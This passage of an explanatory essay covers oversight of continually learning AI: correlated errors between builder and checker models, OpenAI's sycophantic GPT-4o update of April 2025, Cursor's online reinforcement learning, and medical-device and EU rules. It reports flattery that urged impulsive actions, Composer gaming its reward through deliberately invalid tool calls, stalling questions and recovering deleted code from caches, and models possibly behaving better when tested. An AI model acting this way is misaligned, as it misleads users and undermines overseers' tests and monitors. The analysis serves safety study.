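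The same paper explains this success as compression. The method selects the set of labels to which the original model assigns the highest probability as a whole, which is also the set with the shortest description given what the model has already learned. This works if the model has learned well, and a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The paper therefore calls the relabelling unsupervised but the complete training process "semi-supervised".

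Consistency alone is weak evidence that a model's judgements are correct. The closed learner in Zenil and colleagues' experiment was always consistent but predicted little better than chance. A language model starts with far more knowledge, but it still can't work out from consistency whether a particular mail provider counts newsletters as spam, because labelling all newsletters as spam is as consistent as labelling none of them as spam.

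### Does a second model count as outside?

A second model that the learner's updates can't change is outside the learning loop, but how much it adds depends on how much its mistakes differ from the learner's. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. Together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, but if they always miss the same errors, they miss 10%, the same as one checker alone.

Real checkers are likely to fall somewhere between fully independent and identical, even if neither copies the other. Suppose 20% of errors are hard to spot, and each checker independently misses half of those and catches all the rest. Each then misses 10% of all errors. Both miss the same quarter of the hard errors, which is 5% of all errors, or five times the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all errors.

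Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this reasoning to models that write software and models that check it. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the builder makes a certain kind of mistake on task $x$, and $t(x)$ the probability that the checker misses it. If chance affects the two separately on any given task, the probability that a mistake gets past both is

$$P_{\text{esc}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

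The first term, the product of the two average rates, is the usual estimate. The covariance is positive when the builder makes more mistakes on the tasks where the checker misses more of them. This can happen because some tasks are hard for any model, or because both models learned the same errors from the same data.

To measure the effect, Ghanem proposes comparing how often the checker misses the builder's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes planted by someone else:

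$$\rho = \frac{\text{miss rate on the builder's mistakes}}{\text{miss rate on planted mistakes}}$$

If $\rho$ is 1, the two models' errors are independent. Suppose a coding model makes a mistake in 20% of its programs, and a reviewing model misses 10% of planted mistakes but 40% of the coding model's mistakes. Then $\rho$ is 40% / 10% = 4, and 8% of all programs contain a mistake that the reviewer missed, rather than the 2% expected if the errors were independent. Developers would have to repeat the measurement for each kind of mistake and after every update to either model, which is a lot of work for a system that never stops learning. The result also depends on whether the planted mistakes resemble those that occur in practice.

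Ghanem reviews several measurements that found shared errors, but reports no new ones. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents based on 23 models write 48 versions of the same program, and many versions failed on the same inputs. A majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 problems, and a vote among five models gave less than half the improvement that would have been possible if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

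Competing companies train on much of the same public text, so choosing a second model from a different company is weak evidence of independence. A tool that works by fixed rules, such as a proof checker, doesn't share a language model's tendencies, but it checks only the properties someone has specified. Human reviewers aren't automatically independent either. Ghanem expects reviewers who see a model's verdict first to repeat more of its errors, and recommends that they record their own judgement before seeing the model's.

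A reviewer's usefulness depends on how many mistakes it catches as well as how independent it is. A reviewer that approves half of all mistakes at random is perfectly independent, with a $\rho$ of 1. A reviewer that misses 10% of planted mistakes and 30% of the builder's has a $\rho$ of 3, but it catches 70% of the builder's mistakes, compared with 50% for the random reviewer. Because $\rho$ measures only how far a test on planted mistakes would overestimate a reviewer, it can't show which reviewer to choose.

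Ron and colleagues found that the shared failures occurred mostly where the written specification was difficult or ambiguous. Adding more models might reveal an ambiguity if their outputs differ, but if the outputs all rest on the same assumption, only the person who wrote the specification can say that it was wrong.

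## How systems that keep learning are overseen in practice

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily, despite having a written specification, several kinds of tests and human reviewers. The company had full authority over the update and withdrew it within days. For coding tools that learn from live use and medical devices that change after approval, people instead approve limits in advance and allow updates within them.

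### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was trained partly on its users' reactions, in a slow learning loop with people at every stage. It wasn't strictly a self-learning system, because staff chose each update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Among other things, the signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave.

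The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributes the flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback.

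Some invented numbers show how a useful signal can tip the balance. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight $w$ and the main signal the rest, the honest answer leads by

$$0.2\,(1-w) - 0.4\,w = 0.2 - 0.6\,w$$

With a weight of 10%, the honest answer scores 0.14 higher than the flattering one. Once the weight passes a third, the flattering answer scores higher, and training makes flattery more common wherever the same choice arises.

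OpenAI's test results mostly looked good. The company had no evaluation for flattery, although the Model Spec discouraged it, and the safety tests that could block a launch mainly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But such tests measure, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had added to training. This made the A/B test weaker evidence than it seemed, because a model trained on user approval will tend to do well when tested on user approval.

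The warning came from experts at OpenAI who talk to each new model before launch and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec intends. Some of them felt that this version was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report flattery. Their impressions were the only reason to hold back the update, and OpenAI launched it because users had reacted positively. It later called this "the wrong call".

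The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Restoring the old model couldn't undo anything people had already done on the updated model's advice.

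OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's impression. It also promised to test for flattery, add an opt-in trial phase, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The episode suggests that outside evidence alone is not enough, since the users' clicks came from outside the model and helped to cause the problem. As overseer, OpenAI failed to prevent the error but limited how long it lasted, partly because it still had the earlier version.

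### Coding models that learn from live use

The coding tool Cursor releases new versions of its models to users many times a week and trains on what those users do. SpaceX has renamed the tool Grok Build, according to Smith (2026) in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.

The first of these models was Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it is worth

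$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

Training then follows the policy gradient, a formula for the direction in which to change the parameters $\theta$ to increase the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ is the reward. The average is taken over the current model's actions, so after each update the old data no longer match the model exactly, and Cursor has to give the new model to users to collect more. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times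 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so nearly all of the gain came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

Jackson and colleagues mention no test that a new version of Tab must pass before release. Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, does have one. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours:

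1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' responses into rewards.
2. It adjusts all of the model's weights.
3. It runs the new version through a set of evaluations, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant declines.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are modest, but whether users keep an edit is a good measure of its quality, and flattery does little to make them keep it.

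### The reward hacks in Composer

Composer also found ways to score well without helping the user. It often has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples carried no penalty.

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. Attempting a task with a success rate of $p$ then has an expected reward of $2p-1$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. A broken call has a reward of zero, so on those tasks it gives a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In this example they would then get −1, so an honest attempt could never do worse.

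A second hack was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it learned to postpone risky ones by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave the model no incentive to stop asking and start editing. Staff monitoring the model noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

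Tab's reward also lets the model avoid a penalty by showing nothing, which earns zero. But its designers intended this incentive, because they wanted the model to stay silent when it was unsure. People can't distinguish the two cases by measuring rewards unless they have decided what the model is for.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes reward hacking a greater risk but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to finish will complain. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. The GPT-4o update shows why that condition matters, because users did prefer its flattering answers, at least at first. Programmers usually notice a bad edit sooner than other people notice bad advice, so Cursor's experience may not carry over to general chatbots.

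Simulated training has produced stranger hacks. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once reconstructed a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another task it decompiled Java code to recover an interface. Staff found both hacks with monitoring tools that are themselves AI agents. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explained that a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and try tricks only in the fake one. A model could presumably also behave better in an evaluation than in use, which would make tests a less reliable way to decide whether to approve a new version.

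Cursor could release a version every five hours, or more than 30 a week. Its staff decide what counts as a reward, what the tests contain and what to monitor. They can intervene in the learning loop at any time, but the tests and the users provide the routine protection.

### Medical devices that may change within a plan

Regulators have traditionally approved medical AI only in a "locked" form, which always gives the same result for the same input, because a patient may not recover from a wrong diagnosis. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) distinguishes locked models from adaptive ones, which change in separate stages, and from continually learning ones, which change with every new sample or task. It also notes that locking a model doesn't guarantee steady performance, since the patients and equipment around it may change.

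*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that China's regulator still requires a locked model, meaning a device may not learn while in use. If retraining on new data produces a statistically significant change in performance, the maker must submit the device for review again. Changes to the algorithm itself also normally require a new review.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a more flexible approach called a predetermined change control plan. A December 2022 law gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA recommends that the maker list the specific changes it intends to make, describe how it will develop and test each one, including the pass marks, and assess the risks of each change and of all of them together.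 The current edition (2025) keeps these three parts.

Once the FDA has approved the plan together with the device, the maker can introduce any change that follows the plan without a new review. *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA staff webinar, gives a hypothetical example of software that highlights possible cancers in images of tissue. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to detect cancers faster, as long as the rates of correct positive and negative results stay above fixed levels. The maker could release a retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate without a new review, but would need one for a version that works with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan didn't include that change.

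The maker can't loosen the plan on its own either, because the FDA expects changes to the plan to need a new authorisation. Every change must also keep the device within its intended use. This is close to Zenil and colleagues' requirement that a self-improving system not rewrite the constraints its changes must satisfy.

### Do the plans cover automatic learning?

On paper, the FDA allows software to update itself automatically. Its guidance covers these changes as well as those that involve a human decision, and allows updates that range from once a year to continuous. For automatic updates, the agency suggests that makers set clear limits on how far the software may change, and urges them to discuss the plan with it before applying.

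In practice, makers seem to use the plans for retraining. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for supervising adaptive medical AI, describes the devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation, with controlled testing before any change. One plan in use covers Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the maker retrained the locked model and tested it on patients whose data had not been used for training. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. This procedure doesn't let the device learn by itself in a hospital. Another plan could allow automatic learning, but it would be an exception to the usual practice.

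*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports a count by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in which only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The plans are optional, and the final guidance dates only from the end of 2024, so the low share may partly reflect how new they are.

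The plans also haven't been tried on generative AI. FDA staff confirmed that the guidance applies to it in principle, but the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found in 2026 that the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, with or without a plan. It is easier to state pass marks for software that finds lesions than for a chatbot that answers any medical question.

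### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of a system and changes to the system in separate articles. The three relevant articles all concern high-risk systems, a category that includes most medical AI.

Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't require them to approve each update. This oversight also depends on human attention, which experiments on overseers suggest is often unreliable.

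Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take suitable measures against such feedback loops. For example, a program that ranks job applicants might learn from the careers of the people its users hired. If it wrongly ranked one group low, users would hire few people from that group, and the new data would contain little to correct the mistake.

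Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification later calls for a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, however, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This resembles the American plans, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of these changes must be. A provider who describes them too vaguely therefore risks having to repeat the assessment.

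Medical devices must also meet separate EU rules, which may likewise require a new assessment for an update. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell a model that doesn't change. The proposed reform would add change plans to those rules too, but only for changes that manufacturers can foresee when they apply.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these articles from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.

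### Proposals to ban self-improvement

Some American politicians want to ban the most ambitious learning loops rather than regulate them. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The magazine Reason objected that month that the Act would criminalise AI that already exists.

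A narrower ban would face a similar objection, because its boundary is hard to draw. Cursor uses data from Composer's sessions with users to improve the next version, and AI agents help its staff find faults in the training. A ban that covered this would stop a fairly ordinary product, while one that exempted any loop with a person in it might allow a system whose every proposal is simply approved. Worley's proposed moratorium on systems without a human in the loop has the same difficulty. The argument for a ban is strongest where nobody could reverse a bad update, since OpenAI's rollback and Cursor's corrections both came after the faulty model had reached users.

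### Approving limits instead of updates

These systems and rules differ mainly in what people approve:

| System or rule | What people approve | What happens to each update |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in April 2025 | Each release | Staff weigh tests and impressions, then decide |
| Composer | The reward, the tests and the monitoring | Cursor releases it if the tests show no significant decline |
| US device with a change plan | The permitted changes, methods and pass marks | The maker tests it, without a new FDA review |
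| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | Changes the provider has fixed in advance | No new conformity assessment if it stays within them |
| Medical devices in China | The locked version and each major change | Major changes need a new review |

Approval shifts from individual updates to preset limits when updates become frequent or reviews become expensive. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) explains that in medicine this happens because approval was designed for a product that stays the same. But the shift has not gone as far as the rules allow. Composer comes closest to continuous learning under preset limits, but a company set those limits itself. In medicine, where the limits are legally binding, the maker usually still carries out each update.

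Limits can catch only the problems that someone thought to measure. Even if OpenAI had set strict pass marks for every test it had in April 2025, the flattering model would probably have met them. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticises the guidance on medical AI for not specifying how to measure safety and effectiveness over time. It proposes limits on, for example, the worst likely losses and how inaccurate a device's stated probabilities can become.

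Small declines can also add up. Suppose a plan lets each new version detect up to two percentage points fewer cases than the one before. A device that starts by detecting 90% of cases could be down to 70% after ten updates that each passed. If every version must instead come within two points of the original, detection can't fall below 88%. The FDA asks makers to compare each modified version with the unmodified device, which guards against this. Fibresolve's overall targets are fixed in the same way, but its performance in subgroups is compared with the previous version's. This makes no difference for the first update, when the previous version is the original, but it could let declines add up over several updates.

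Repeated testing creates another gap, because the chance of having approved at least one bad update grows with every test. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops guarantees for a related problem, in which an AI analyst judges a series of studies while its procedure keeps changing. For each study, the analyst can accept a finding, decline to accept it, or defer to a human expert. The guarantees limit how often it accepts a false finding, such as that a copy of a drug works like the original when it doesn't. An analyst could meet them by deferring every study, so they don't limit the experts' workload.

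Even with good limits, someone has to notice when a device crosses them in use. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline, because such a decline isn't an event that anyone has to report. If a device's detection rate falls from 90% to 85%, it misses five more patients in every hundred who have the disease. Each of those misses looks like the ten it would have made anyway, so only a count across many patients would show the decline.

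When a learning system causes harm, its learning also makes it harder to establish who was at fault. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that, under the EU's 1985 product liability rules, a victim had to prove that the product was defective when it went on the market and that the defect caused the harm. That test is poorly suited to a fault that a cleaning robot learned six months later, and by the time an expert examines the robot, it may have learned something else. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning, among other things. A victim would still benefit from a record of every version, including the one running on the day of the accident.
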